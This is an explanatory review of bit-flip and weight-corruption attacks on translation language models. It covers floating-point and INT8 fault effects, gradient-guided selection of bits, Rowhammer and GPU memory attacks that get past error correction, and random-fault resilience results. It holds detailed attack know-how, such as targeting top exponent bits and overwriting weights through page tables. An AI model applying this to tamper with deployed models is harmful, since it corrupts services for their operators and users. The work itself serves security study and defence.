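# Fault-injection and weight-corruption attacks on sequence-to-sequence language models

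## How a sequence model stores its weights and what a flipped bit does

A sequence-to-sequence language model turns one sequence of text into another, such as a German sentence into its English translation. It consists of a fixed series of calculations and a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values come from training. To run the model, a computer loads the weights from a file into memory and uses the same weights for every sentence. Fault-injection and weight-corruption attacks change some of these weights after training. An attacker may edit the file or disturb the memory of the running machine, for instance through Rowhammer, a weakness in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. The smallest possible change is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes 1 or a 1 becomes 0. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker deliberately flips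 selected weight bits to change what the model does. Hardware also produces such faults by accident.

Early work on these attacks concerned image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. In *Seeds of SEED*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues extended the attacks to machine translation with a method they named NMT-Stroke. They pointed out that a translation model can produce any text, so an attacker can aim for a particular sentence, but that people usually read translations and would notice gibberish. Whether a flipped bit produces gibberish, a fluent but wrong sentence or no visible change depends largely on what the weight does in the model and how the machine encodes its value.

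### From a sentence to its translation

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. In the original design, an encoder converts the input sentence into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), and a decoder produces the translation from those vectors, one piece at a time.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) gives "translate English to German: That is good." as an example input for its model, T5. The correct output is "Das ist gut." A tokeniser first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The English–German model of Vaswani and colleagues had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector called the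 embedding, which has 512 entries in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues. These vectors then go through a stack of encoder layers, six in that base model. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes some information from the other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the vector for "good" also reflects the words around it and the instruction to translate into German.

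The decoder begins with only a start marker. Its layers resemble the encoder's, with an additional attention step that draws on the encoder's vectors. At the top of the stack sits the output head, a matrix that turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If "Das" has the highest probability, the simplest procedure picks "Das", appends it to the output and runs the decoder again with "Das" as part of its input. Then come "ist", "gut", the full stop and an end marker, at which generation stops. (Real tokenisers may split these words further.) In symbols, for an input x and output tokens y₁ to yₘ,

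P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Because the model produces text one token at a time, a wrong token becomes part of the input for every later token, and a small disturbance early in a sentence can change the rest of it. If a fault keeps the end marker improbable, the model continues producing text until it reaches a length limit.

### The groups of weights

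An attention step uses four weight matrices. The first three multiply the incoming vectors to give queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), and the step then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V,

where dₖ is the length of a key vector. Each query gets a matching score with each key, softmax turns the scores into proportions, and the result is an average of the value vectors in those proportions. Several such calculations, or heads, run side by side (eight in the base model), and a fourth matrix, the output projection, combines their results. The query and key weights therefore only settle how much each value counts. As long as the arithmetic stays finite, a corrupted query weight can point the average at the wrong words but cannot make it larger than the values that go into it. Value and output weights have no such limit.

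The feed-forward step multiplies each vector by one matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The model adds each step's output to its input. It also applies normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard spread and then multiplies each entry by a stored gain. T5 normalises before each step, while the original design normalises afterwards. Normalisation offers little protection against a very large fault. If one entry out of 512 is 10³⁰, rescaling leaves that entry dominant and squeezes the other 511 to almost the same value.

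| Weight group | What it does | Size in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query and key projections | Set how much each token counts in the average | 262,144 weights each per attention step |
| Value projection | Supplies the content of the average | 262,144 per attention step |
| Output projection | Combines the heads | 262,144 per attention step |
| Feed-forward layers | Transform each vector separately | About 2.1 million per layer |
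| Normalisation | Rescales each vector | 1,024 per normalisation |
| Output head | Scores every token in the vocabulary | About 19 million |

The output projection in every attention step is different from the output head, which occurs once. In both the original Transformer and T5, the output head and the embeddings share one stored matrix, so flipping a single bit in that matrix affects both how the model reads a token and how it scores that token as output.

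Cai and colleagues attacked two model families, T5 and OPUS-MT, which both have this encoder-decoder form. *OPUS-MT* (Tiedemann and Thottingal, 2020) describes a collection of over 1,000 free-to-download translation models with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and eight attention heads in each layer.

Many newer translation models drop the encoder. A decoder-only language model places the instruction, the source sentence and the translation in one continuous sequence and processes it all with one stack of layers. It still turns one sequence into another, and it has all the weight groups above except those for the decoder's attention to the encoder. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes open translation models of this kind, trained from Gemma 3, a family of general language models. In *8B submission to the WMT26 General MT task*, foksly describes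 a decoder-only model of about 8 billion parameters entered in this year's WMT translation competition. *Mitrasamgraha* (2026) reports clearly better results on classical Sanskrit from the decoder-only Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 than from three encoder-decoder models, which often produced nonsense without further training. Encoder-decoder models are still in use, though. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes one system of each kind, built for Meta's attempt to cover 1,600 languages. Results on T5 and OPUS-MT are therefore directly relevant to the encoder-decoder models in use, but to decoder-only models only so far as the shared parts behave alike.

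### What a flip does to a floating-point weight

Computers usually hold weights in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. The 32-bit format, FP32, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. If s is the sign bit, E the exponent field as a whole number and m the mantissa field as a whole number, the value is

(−1)ˢ × (1 + m/2²³) × 2^(E − 127)

for E from 1 to 254. The format treats the two remaining cases separately. E = 0 gives zero and numbers very close to it, (−1)ˢ × (m/2²³) × 2⁻¹²⁶. E = 255 gives infinity when m is 0 and otherwise "not a number" (NaN), the code for an undefined result.

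The number 0.5 is 1 × 2⁻¹, so E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. For 1.5, which is 1.5 × 2⁰, E is 127, or 01111111. The same flip gives 11111111, or 255, and because the mantissa is not zero, the value becomes NaN. For 2.5, which is 1.25 × 2¹, E is 128, or 10000000. The flip clears the exponent field, and the value becomes 0.25 × 2⁻¹²⁶, about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹. Flipping the lowest exponent bit changes E by one, which only doubles or halves the value.

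| Weight | Exponent field | Top exponent bit flipped | Lowest exponent bit flipped | Sign bit flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 01111001 | 6.8 × 10³⁶ | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 01111110 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 01111111 | NaN | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| 2.5 | 10000000 | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ | 5.0 | −2.5 |

Flipping the top exponent bit of 1.5 gives NaN, but *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) prints the result as about 3.1 × 10³⁸, which would be correct for a weight of about 0.91. The rest of the paper's example is correct, including the point that flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes 1.5 by only about 10⁻⁷. The error matters a little because NaN behaves differently from a large number. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the fault spreads through every later calculation that uses the result.

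Cai and colleagues discuss a 64-bit format, with 11 exponent bits and 52 stored mantissa bits, and state that a weight between −2 and 2 remains in that range whichever bit flips. This is true of every bit except the top exponent bit. That bit is 0 in any weight of this size, and while it stays 0, no change to the lower bits can raise the weight's magnitude to 2 or more. Flipping it to 1 turns 0.5 into 2¹⁰²³, about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. Their own tests also contradict the statement, since one flip of that bit could reduce a translation to a single repeated word. The 64-bit format is also an odd choice for these models. By their count, the German–English model has 104 million parameters, which would take up 832 MB in this format, whereas Hugging Face's *MarianMT* documentation puts each OPUS-MT model at about 298 MB on disk. The argument about the top bit also holds in FP32.

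Large language models more often use BF16, which keeps the sign bit and all 8 exponent bits of FP32 but only 7 mantissa bits. It covers the same range of sizes as FP32 with less precision (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026, *TFL*). The exponent flips in the table have the same effect in BF16, but flipping the lowest mantissa bit has a larger effect, changing 1.5 by about 0.008.

### What a flip does to an INT8 weight

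Even smaller formats save more memory. A model with 12 billion weights needs 48 GB in FP32, 24 GB in BF16 and 12 GB at one byte per weight. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to shrink a model of that size, Gemma 3 12B, for translation. INT8, a common one-byte format, stores each weight as an integer, with a scale shared by many weights. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the scale Δ is the largest absolute weight in a matrix divided by 127. The stored integer q is the weight divided by Δ and rounded, and the model computes with Δ × q.

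The eight bits, b₇ down to b₀, encode q in two's complement:

q = −128 b₇ + 64 b₆ + 32 b₅ + 16 b₄ + 8 b₃ + 4 b₂ + 2 b₁ + b₀.

Suppose the largest weight in the matrix is 0.635, so Δ is 0.005. A weight of 0.015 is then stored as the integer 3, which is 00000011. Flipping the sign bit b₇ gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125, and the weight becomes −0.625. Flipping b₆ instead would have made it 0.335, and flipping b₀ would have made it 0.010.

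Flipping a bit in a stored integer cannot produce NaN or 10³⁸, because q always stays between −128 and 127. Guo and colleagues conclude that INT8 models are more robust and typically take more flips to attack. This is reasonable with respect to the damage per flip, but the flip in the example still made the weight over forty times larger in magnitude and reversed its sign. A bounded error also leaves the rest of the calculation working, which may suit an attacker who wants fluent output.

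### Three scores

Translation research has long relied on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a produced text and a reference text. It counts what fraction of the single words in the output also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words, giving p₁ to p₄. A word or run earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the reference. The score is

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

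where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is a penalty below 1.

If the reference is "The bridge is now open to all traffic" and the output is "The bridge is now closed to all traffic", the output matches the reference in seven of eight words, five of seven pairs, three of six triples and one of five runs of four. The product is 7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5 = 1/16, its fourth root is 1/2, and BLEU is 50. That is high by the usual standards. The original Transformer scored 28.4 from English to German, and the OPUS-MT model that Cai and colleagues tested scored 25.69 from German to English. (Scores for a test set pool the counts over all its sentences.) Yet the output reverses the meaning of the reference, while an accurate paraphrase in other words could score close to zero. Alastruey and colleagues criticize BLEU more generally for failing to capture whether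 a translation has the right meaning. This is a serious gap for measuring weight tampering, because a careful attacker would want a small, fluent and harmful change.

Cai and colleagues use BLEU in two opposite ways. When they measure random damage, the reference is a correct translation, and a high score means the model still translates well. When they measure a successful attack, the reference is the target output, the text the attacker wants, and a high score means the model's output is close to it. They also report the exact match rate, the share of outputs identical to the target output. An output that differs by even one comma counts as a failure. If the model produces exactly the target output for 2,950 of 3,000 test sentences, the rate is 98.3%.

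Work on general language models more often reports perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If a three-token text received probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. On the WikiText-2 collection, Wang and colleagues measured 8.43 for an undamaged Llama-2-7B and 13.58 for Gemma-2-2B. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the useful comparison is between one model before a flip and the same model after it. Perplexity on ordinary text also cannot reveal a fault that shows up only on a few selected inputs.

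### What the gradient predicts

The German–English OPUS-MT model has over 3 billion weight bits if each of its 104 million parameters takes 32 bits, and nobody can try each flip in turn. Attack searches therefore borrow a tool from training. The loss is a number for how far the model is from a desired output, usually the average of −log p over the desired tokens. The gradient gives, for each weight w, the slope of the loss L as that weight alone changes. For a small change Δw,

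change in L ≈ (∂L/∂w) × Δw.

If the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is 0.3, lowering that weight by 0.01 should lower the loss by about 0.003. One backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all the weights, which is why the method needs a copy of the model's weights. Training uses these slopes to move the model towards correct answers. An attacker can use the same calculation with a different sentence in place of the correct one.

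However, the number format fixes Δw for each flip, so an attacker cannot choose a small step. For the toy loss L = (w − 1)², the slope at w = 0.5 is −1. Based on that slope, raising w by 0.01 should lower the loss by 0.01, which is close to the true fall of 0.0099. Flipping the lowest exponent bit raises w to 1.0, and the predicted fall is 0.5, twice the real fall of 0.25. Flipping the top exponent bit produces a predicted fall that is enormous, but the loss actually rises to about 3 × 10⁷⁶. Cai and colleagues therefore use the product of slope and change only to shortlist candidate bits, then flip each one and measure the resulting loss.

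## Who could change a deployed model's weights

A gradient search produces a list of bits to flip. Flipping them on somebody else's computer is a separate problem, more one of computer security than of machine learning, and papers on weight attacks often assume it has been solved. Weights can also change by accident, and attackers have methods other than flipping bits.

### Accidents, Rowhammer, edited files and faulty code

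A soft error is an accidental bit flip that occurs when a charged particle, for example from cosmic radiation, disturbs a memory cell without damaging it. Nobody chooses which bit flips, so the effect depends on how well the model tolerates a change in a random weight.

Rowhammer lets a program flip bits in memory it has no permission to write to. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) holds each bit as a small electrical charge that leaks, so the memory must refresh every cell regularly, typically every 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4, according to *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each access to a row speeds up the leakage in the rows beside it, and enough accesses between two refreshes drain some cells so far that their bits change. One user's program can therefore change another user's data, even though the operating system keeps the two separate.

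Someone who can edit the model file, or get a user to download an altered copy, can change any number of weights by any amount, so flip budgets and number formats are irrelevant. The change also survives every restart. A checksum (a short number computed from the file's contents) will expose the edit if the user has a trustworthy value to compare it with. Cai and colleagues mention earlier attacks in which someone implants a hidden behaviour in a pre-trained model and redistributes it. Their own attack assumes a genuine model from a trusted supplier, and they call it potentially more dangerous because the tampering happens after deployment. That reasoning is fair but incomplete, because anyone can copy a public translation model, alter it and upload it again without the hardware obstacles of Rowhammer.

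A fault can also corrupt the program that runs the model. The weights stay correct, but the program uses them in the wrong calculation, so checking the weights does not reveal the fault.

Adversarial inputs and poisoned training data can make a model produce wrong output without altering its deployed weights. In *Seq2Sick* (2020), Cheng, Yi and colleagues altered words in the input so that a sequence-to-sequence model produced keywords of the attacker's choice. The model stays intact, so it processes the next user's sentence normally. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2021), Xu, Wang and colleagues planted false sentence pairs in the training data so that the model learned the wrong translation. That attacker never touches the finished model but has to act before training. A Rowhammer attacker doesn't need to control the input or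 the training data, but has to meet four demanding conditions: knowing the weights, sharing the machine, getting the right bits to flip and having the change last long enough to matter.

### Knowing the weights

Cai and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that users often deploy public models as they are. They count thousands of pre-trained models on Hugging Face, covering more than 140 languages. T5 and OPUS-MT are free to download, so the assumption holds for an operator who runs either one unchanged.

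The assumption that an attacker knows the model's weights is much less plausible for companies that train their own models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, call it overly strong, because owners usually train on private data and treat the weights as their main intellectual property. Further training a public model on in-house texts also changes its weights, so the attacker can compute gradients only for the public version, and these only approximate the deployed model's gradients.

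In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to attack a model without access to its weights. They take a public model with the same architecture, find the layer where the spread of internal signals changes most, and select large weights there that are applied to strong signals. They report that corrupting the weights at these locations still damages the model after it has been further trained for another task. They present this as an attack that needs only the architecture, but that seems too strong, because the further-trained model still derives from the public one. Two models with the same architecture trained separately from scratch need not develop their strongest signals in the same places. The method always flips the most significant bit of the selected weight, which suits general damage better than making the model produce a particular sentence.

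An attacker might also read the weights directly. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) extracted a language model's weights from the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. But they first had to gain access to all of that memory, and an attacker with that access can do more harm than flipping a few bits would.

### Sharing the machine

Rowhammer only affects memory cells near those that the attacker's program can access, so the program must run on the same machine as the model. Cloud computing makes this plausible. Chen and colleagues assume a shared service on which the attacker is a user without special rights. Programs from different users can also share a GPU, either by taking turns or by running side by side.

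Translation models often run on machines where no outsider runs code, such as a phone, a company's own server or a machine that only one customer rents. An attacker would first have to break into such a machine or trick someone into running a program on it. An attacker who can already run code on the same machine also needs some influence over where the system places the weights, because they must sit in memory cells that can flip. The placement is easiest to predict when nobody else is using the memory.

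Who could change the weights also depends on which memory holds them. Much of the Rowhammer research on models concerns the central processor's (CPU's) main memory, but the weights of large models are usually in GPU memory. An OPUS-MT model with about 100 million weights runs comfortably on a CPU, while a translation model with 12 billion weights is normally too large to do so.

### Getting the right bits to flip

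Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, so before an attack, the attacker tests the memory and records which cells flip and in which direction. Guo and colleagues did this on a machine with two 4 GB DDR3 modules and found 5,490,033 flippable bits, about half of them in each direction. If that count covers both modules, about one bit in 12,500 can be flipped.

Roy and colleagues object that most attack designs assume any bit can be flipped. They cite a figure of 0.05% for the share of memory cells that are vulnerable, and stress that the locations differ even between chips of the same make. They also object that attacks flip bits the attacker did not target, and a rough calculation supports this. A memory page, the block in which systems usually allocate memory, has 32,768 bits. At 0.05%, about 16 of them are vulnerable, and perhaps 8 of those turn a 0 into a 1. With 32-bit weights,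 one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, so about one page in four would contain a flip that turns a small weight into an enormous one. At the density that Guo and colleagues measured, it would be one page in 24. An attack that changed 50 pages at random would cause about twelve such flips at the first density and two at the second.

An attacker can avoid many of these accidents by choosing pages carefully. Roy and colleagues' method matches pages of weights to pages of memory by considering every flip that each memory page is known to produce. On three DDR4 chips, they made two small image classifiers give the attacker's answer to nearly 90% of images carrying a trigger, while accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. It is unclear whether the same approach could force a translation model to produce a fluent sentence, since that requires many correct tokens in a row.

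Cai and colleagues simulated their attack on translation models rather than running it on real memory. They measured which cells could be flipped on a DDR3 machine and restricted their search to bits whose position within a page matched that of a vulnerable cell. They then modelled the flips on translation models running on a separate GPU platform. The search restriction accounts for the position of each wanted flip but not for unwanted flips. Their Rowhammer results therefore show that suitable positions exist, but provide little evidence about whether a real attack would leave the rest of the model working.

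Almalky and colleagues leave the physical bit flipping as a later step for existing hardware attacks. Guo and colleagues go further and describe Rowhammer flips on their DDR3 machine, along with a test on one DDR4 module. But the DDR3 machine's 8 GB of memory could not have held their models whole, because even in INT8, a model with 8 billion weights would leave no room for the operating system. So their accuracy figures for complete models probably come from flips applied in software.

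Other teams have attacked working models through real memory hardware. *ROBBIN* used DDR4 memory, as did Chen and colleagues, who damaged the program code instead of the weights. *GPUHammer* (2025) used bit flips in GPU memory to lower the accuracy of machine-learning models. According to Lin, Yan and colleagues, earlier GPU work also removed a language model's safety restrictions. None of these demonstrations made a translation model produce a sentence chosen by the attacker.

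### Which memory is vulnerable, and what error correction stops

DDR5, the newest generation of main memory in these studies, has proved harder to attack. Guo and colleagues report that ZenHammer, the first successful attack on it, worked on only one of ten modules. Later analyses attributed the difficulty to more frequent refreshes and other countermeasures, and found no evidence that the memory cells were more resistant. Another attack, Phoenix, then bypassed those countermeasures and reliably produced bit flips.

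Recent results make GPU memory look less safe than it once did. *GPUHammer* reported eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, after 30 hours of testing per memory bank, and none on an A100 server card or a laptop RTX 3080. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported about 73,000 to 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. For comparison, it cites 550,000 per gigabyte for Blacksmith, a well-known attack on DDR4.

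Those counts come from cards with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra check bits, two bytes for every 32 bytes of data on these cards. It corrects one flipped bit in a protected block and detects two, but three flips can produce the same check result as one, causing ECC to flip a fourth bit that was correct. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026) notes that ECC had been enough to stop both *GPUHammer* and *GPUBreach*, and that NVIDIA had told worried owners to turn it on.

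Lin, Qu and colleagues got past ECC on the A6000. With ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until a reset. They also found a triple flip that ECC silently miscorrected. They took control of the host computer by directing such errors at the page tables, which record what memory each program may use. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this result for all four cards, but the other three were in a cloud that gave no option to enable ECC, so only the A6000 result tests ECC in use.

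| Memory | Result without effective ECC | Evidence against ECC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DDR3 | 5.49 million flippable bits on two modules (Guo and colleagues) | Earlier attacks got past it |
| DDR4 | Flips on three chips (Roy and colleagues) and up to 550,000 per gigabyte with Blacksmith | Earlier attacks got past it |
| DDR5 | One of ten modules with ZenHammer; reliable flips with Phoenix | Attacks succeeded despite ECC inside the memory chips |
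| GDDR6 | Flips on four workstation card models (Lin, Qu and colleagues) | Defeated on the one card tested with ECC on |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | No flips on an A30 or an A100 | No successful attack to test it against |

The last row matters most for large models, because data-centre cards such as the A100 use HBM. Lin, Yan and colleagues know of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with this memory. Lin, Qu and colleagues got no flips from several newer cards, including the L4, L40 and RTX 4090. They write in their discussion that every GDDR6 card they tested from one NVIDIA chip family was vulnerable, but their appendix lists two more from that family, the A10 and the RTX 3080 Mobile, with no flips. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the A6000 went from eight known flips to more than 100,000 per gigabyte in about a year, with no change to the card.

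ECC is still a serious obstacle to flipping selected weight bits. Lin, Qu and colleagues assume that each protected block covers 16 bytes, or eight BF16 weights. To change one weight unnoticed, an attacker would need at least three flips in its block and would have to accept a fourth. With ECC off, they found two triple flips in total across four cards, while NMT-Stroke needs dozens of separate changes.

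An attacker who controls the page tables can get around ECC. They can write anywhere in GPU memory, so they can overwrite the weights directly, and the card will compute valid check bits for the new values. Lin, Yan and colleagues gained this access with ECC off, and Lin, Qu and colleagues gained it with ECC on. Neither team used it to rewrite a translation model, but an attacker with this access would no longer be limited by the number of bits they could flip. ECC is also often off. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that disabled it by default on the A6000 and A4000, probably because it can reduce speed by up to 10% and take up about 6% of the memory.

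### How long the change lasts

A running model reads its weights but does not need to write to them, so nothing overwrites a flipped bit. A memory refresh preserves the flipped value. The fault then affects every request until the operator reloads the model. Roy and colleagues consider their attack most relevant to services that keep one copy of a model running for a long time. The file on disk stays correct, so an investigator who checks only the file will find nothing wrong.

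Restarting the service undoes an attack on weights in memory. It loads clean weights, probably into different memory pages, and the attacker has to begin again. If the service moves to another machine, the attacker's record of vulnerable memory cells becomes useless. A model that an operator loads for one batch of documents and then closes is a poor target. If the attacker edits the weight file instead, each restart reloads the changed weights, but the evidence remains on disk.

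### Faults in the program

An attacker who flips bits in a model's compiled code doesn't need to know its weights. Chen and colleagues studied neural networks that a compiler had turned into stand-alone programs. They compiled several models with the same structure but different weights and looked for bits that broke all of them when flipped. About 70% of the bits they selected also broke the victim's program, against 2% for a baseline search. On DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 flips reduced image classifiers to random guessing, and INT8-style compression of the weights gave no protection. Each program had an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits, so an attacker has many memory cells to choose from.

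FrameFlip, which Li, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, flips one bit in library code that common machine-learning frameworks share, so it does not depend on the particular model. Lin, Yan and colleagues did something similar on a GPU by changing a single branch, a point where the program chooses between two paths, in NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. The accuracy of the models they tested fell from as much as 80% to zero.

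Faults in code held in CPU memory can also affect a model running on a GPU. *JITterFlip* (2026) concerns software that compiles parts of its own code while serving a language model and keeps that code in CPU memory. Flipping a single bit of that code with Rowhammer worsened the predictions of four models or made them about 100 times slower, without any access to GPU memory. Large models on HBM cards may therefore be exposed through CPU memory.

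These attacks need fewer flips and less knowledge than attacks on weights, but their effects are cruder. Chen and colleagues expect that their method could also make a model assign selected inputs to a chosen class. Making a model produce a chosen sentence is much harder, because the matrix-multiplication code is the same for every word and the information about particular words is in the weights.

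## What random faults do to translations and other generated text

Radiation, ageing chips and stray flips from Rowhammer attacks all change bits that nobody chose. These random faults matter to anyone who runs a translation service. They also provide a baseline for judging attacks, because choosing bits carefully gains an attacker little if random flips do the same damage. Published results vary widely, mostly because the experiments flipped different bits. A single flip can make a translation model repeat one word, while hundreds of thousands of flips can leave another language model working almost normally.

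### One flip at a time in OPUS-MT

Cai and colleagues ran 100 sentences through the German–English OPUS-MT model, which scored 25.69 BLEU before any faults were injected. They then flipped the top exponent bit of randomly chosen weights, one flip at a time, and kept a separate score for each group of weights.

| Weight group | BLEU after one flip of the top exponent bit |
| --- | --- |
| Query projection | 25.49 ± 2.35 |
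| Key projection | 25.39 ± 1.08 |
| Value projection | 0.01 |
| Output projection | 0.01 |
| Feed-forward, first matrix | 0.08 ± 0.19 |
| Feed-forward, second matrix | 0.01 |
| Normalisation | 1.67 ± 6.47 |
| Output head and embeddings | 0.14 ± 0.15 |

A flip in a query or key weight lowered the score by about 1%, while the same flip almost anywhere else destroyed the translation. In one example, a German sentence was translated as the word "of" repeated over and over. When the top exponent bits were excluded, more than 10,000 random flips caused no noticeable loss. Almost all the model's weights lie between −2 and 2, where flipping the other bits can change them only by a limited amount. Ten thousand weights are also only about 0.01% of the total.

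Cai and colleagues attribute the tolerance of query and key weights to their limited role in the attention average. For example, a head might compare the word about to be written with ten source words. In a model with the original base Transformer's dimensions, the head's query has 64 entries, and a flipped query weight makes one of them enormous, perhaps 10³⁶. Each source word's matching score then depends almost entirely on the same entry of its key. Softmax gives all the attention to the word with the highest score, so the head returns that word's value vector instead of a mixture of all ten. The choice of word is arbitrary, but the vector has an ordinary size. OPUS-MT has 18 attention steps with eight heads each, so 143 other heads still work, and they usually carry enough information for a good translation.

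A flipped value weight puts an enormous number in one entry of every source word's value vector, so the same entry is enormous in any average of those vectors. The output projection spreads the error over all 512 entries of its result, which the model then adds to a much smaller vector. Every position ends up with nearly the same vector, whatever the sentence was. The decoder then computes nearly the same scores at each step and picks the same word each time, which would explain the repeated "of".

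If the spreads in the table are standard deviations over flips, they suggest that many of these effects are all-or-nothing. If one normalisation flip in 15 did nothing and the others reduced BLEU to zero, the mean BLEU would be 1.7 and the standard deviation 6.4, almost exactly as measured. The harmless cases could be stored gains of 2 or more, which the flip shrinks almost to zero instead of enlarging. The query figures fit a similar pattern, in which about one flip in 130 ruins the model and the rest do nothing. That could happen when the matching scores exceed the largest number the format can hold, because softmax then returns NaN.

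Cai and colleagues also describe query and key weights as the bulk of the model, which would make most of it tolerant. This appears to be wrong, because with the base Transformer's dimensions these weights number about 9.4 million, or 9% of the 104 million parameters they count. They also ran these tests only on OPUS-MT. T5's scores could differ because some of its weights have values in the hundreds, and the same flip removes those weights instead of inflating them.

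### Random faults in larger translation models

Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman concluded in 2023 that language models are quite resilient to transient hardware faults. They tested models of 39 to 223 million parameters, a range that includes OPUS-MT and the smallest T5 models, with ten inputs per dataset. Sun, Coalson and colleagues challenged that conclusion in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (2025), using newer models and over 13 million injected faults.

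Their translation test used German–English sentences from the WMT16 collection and three models with 7 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama2-7B are general language models, while ALMA-7B is a version of Llama2-7B trained further for translation. Each run had one fault, which was either one or two flipped bits in a computed value or two flipped bits in a single stored weight. The team did not test single flips in stored weights because they assumed ECC would correct them.

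The average loss over all tasks was 2.28% of the undamaged score. The largest loss, 13.09%, came from weight faults in Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school maths problems. Maths also had the highest average loss of any task, at 3.85%, so the average for translation must be lower, although the paper plots the translation scores without printing them. For a model that scores 25.69 BLEU, a loss below 3.85% would be less than one point.

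The method of choosing words has some effect on how much a fault damages a translation. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, while beam search keeps several partial translations and picks the one with the highest overall probability at the end. With two-bit faults in computed values, ALMA-7B kept more of its translation quality under beam search. A corrupted token lowers the probability of the candidate that contains it, so beam search can choose another. Two candidates protected the model about as well as six and took less time. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama2-7B, the differences were not statistically significant. Sun and colleagues left weight faults out of this comparison because a bad weight affects every step and would have dominated the results. The model also uses the same bad weight to compute every candidate, so there is little reason to expect beam search to help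 against weight faults.

The paper also concludes that fine-tuned text-generation models withstand weight faults better than general ones, perhaps because their training reinforces fluent sentence structure. It supports this with a summarisation model that did better than its base model, Llama3.1-8B. It does not make the same comparison between ALMA-7B and Llama2-7B, so the benefit for translation models is unproven.

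Some language models divide their feed-forward layers into "experts" and use a small router to choose a few of them for each token. Sun and colleagues tested one that uses two of its eight experts for each token. Faults reduced its translation quality less than that of a comparable model without experts, probably because a faulty expert takes part in only some of the later steps. Faults in the router lowered BLEU by 2.1%.

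### Which bits the experiments flipped

A random bit flip in an FP32 weight has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the top exponent bit. About nine in ten of OPUS-MT's weights belong to the sensitive groups, so roughly one random flip in 35 should make the model fail, and the rest should have no noticeable effect. The near-zero scores that Cai and colleagues reported came from flips to the top exponent bit, while the 10,000 flips they found harmless all avoided it. If 10,000 flips were spread evenly over all bits, about 300 would hit top exponent bits, and the model would almost certainly fail.

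The same reasoning explains Sun and colleagues' worst result. On the maths problems, weight faults turned 13.28% of outputs, apparently from Qwen2.5-7B, into repeated or meaningless tokens. The unquantised version of that model uses BF16, and two random flips in a 16-bit weight include the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time. The close match suggests that nearly every hit on that bit ruined the output and that other flips rarely did. The paper's breakdown by bit position supports this, since all the distorted outputs after weight faults came from trials in which the highest bit flipped was the top exponent bit or the sign bit. (The sign-bit trials include those in which both flipped.) An average loss of a few percent therefore reflects a small number of ruined outputs among many normal ones, rather than slight damage from every fault.

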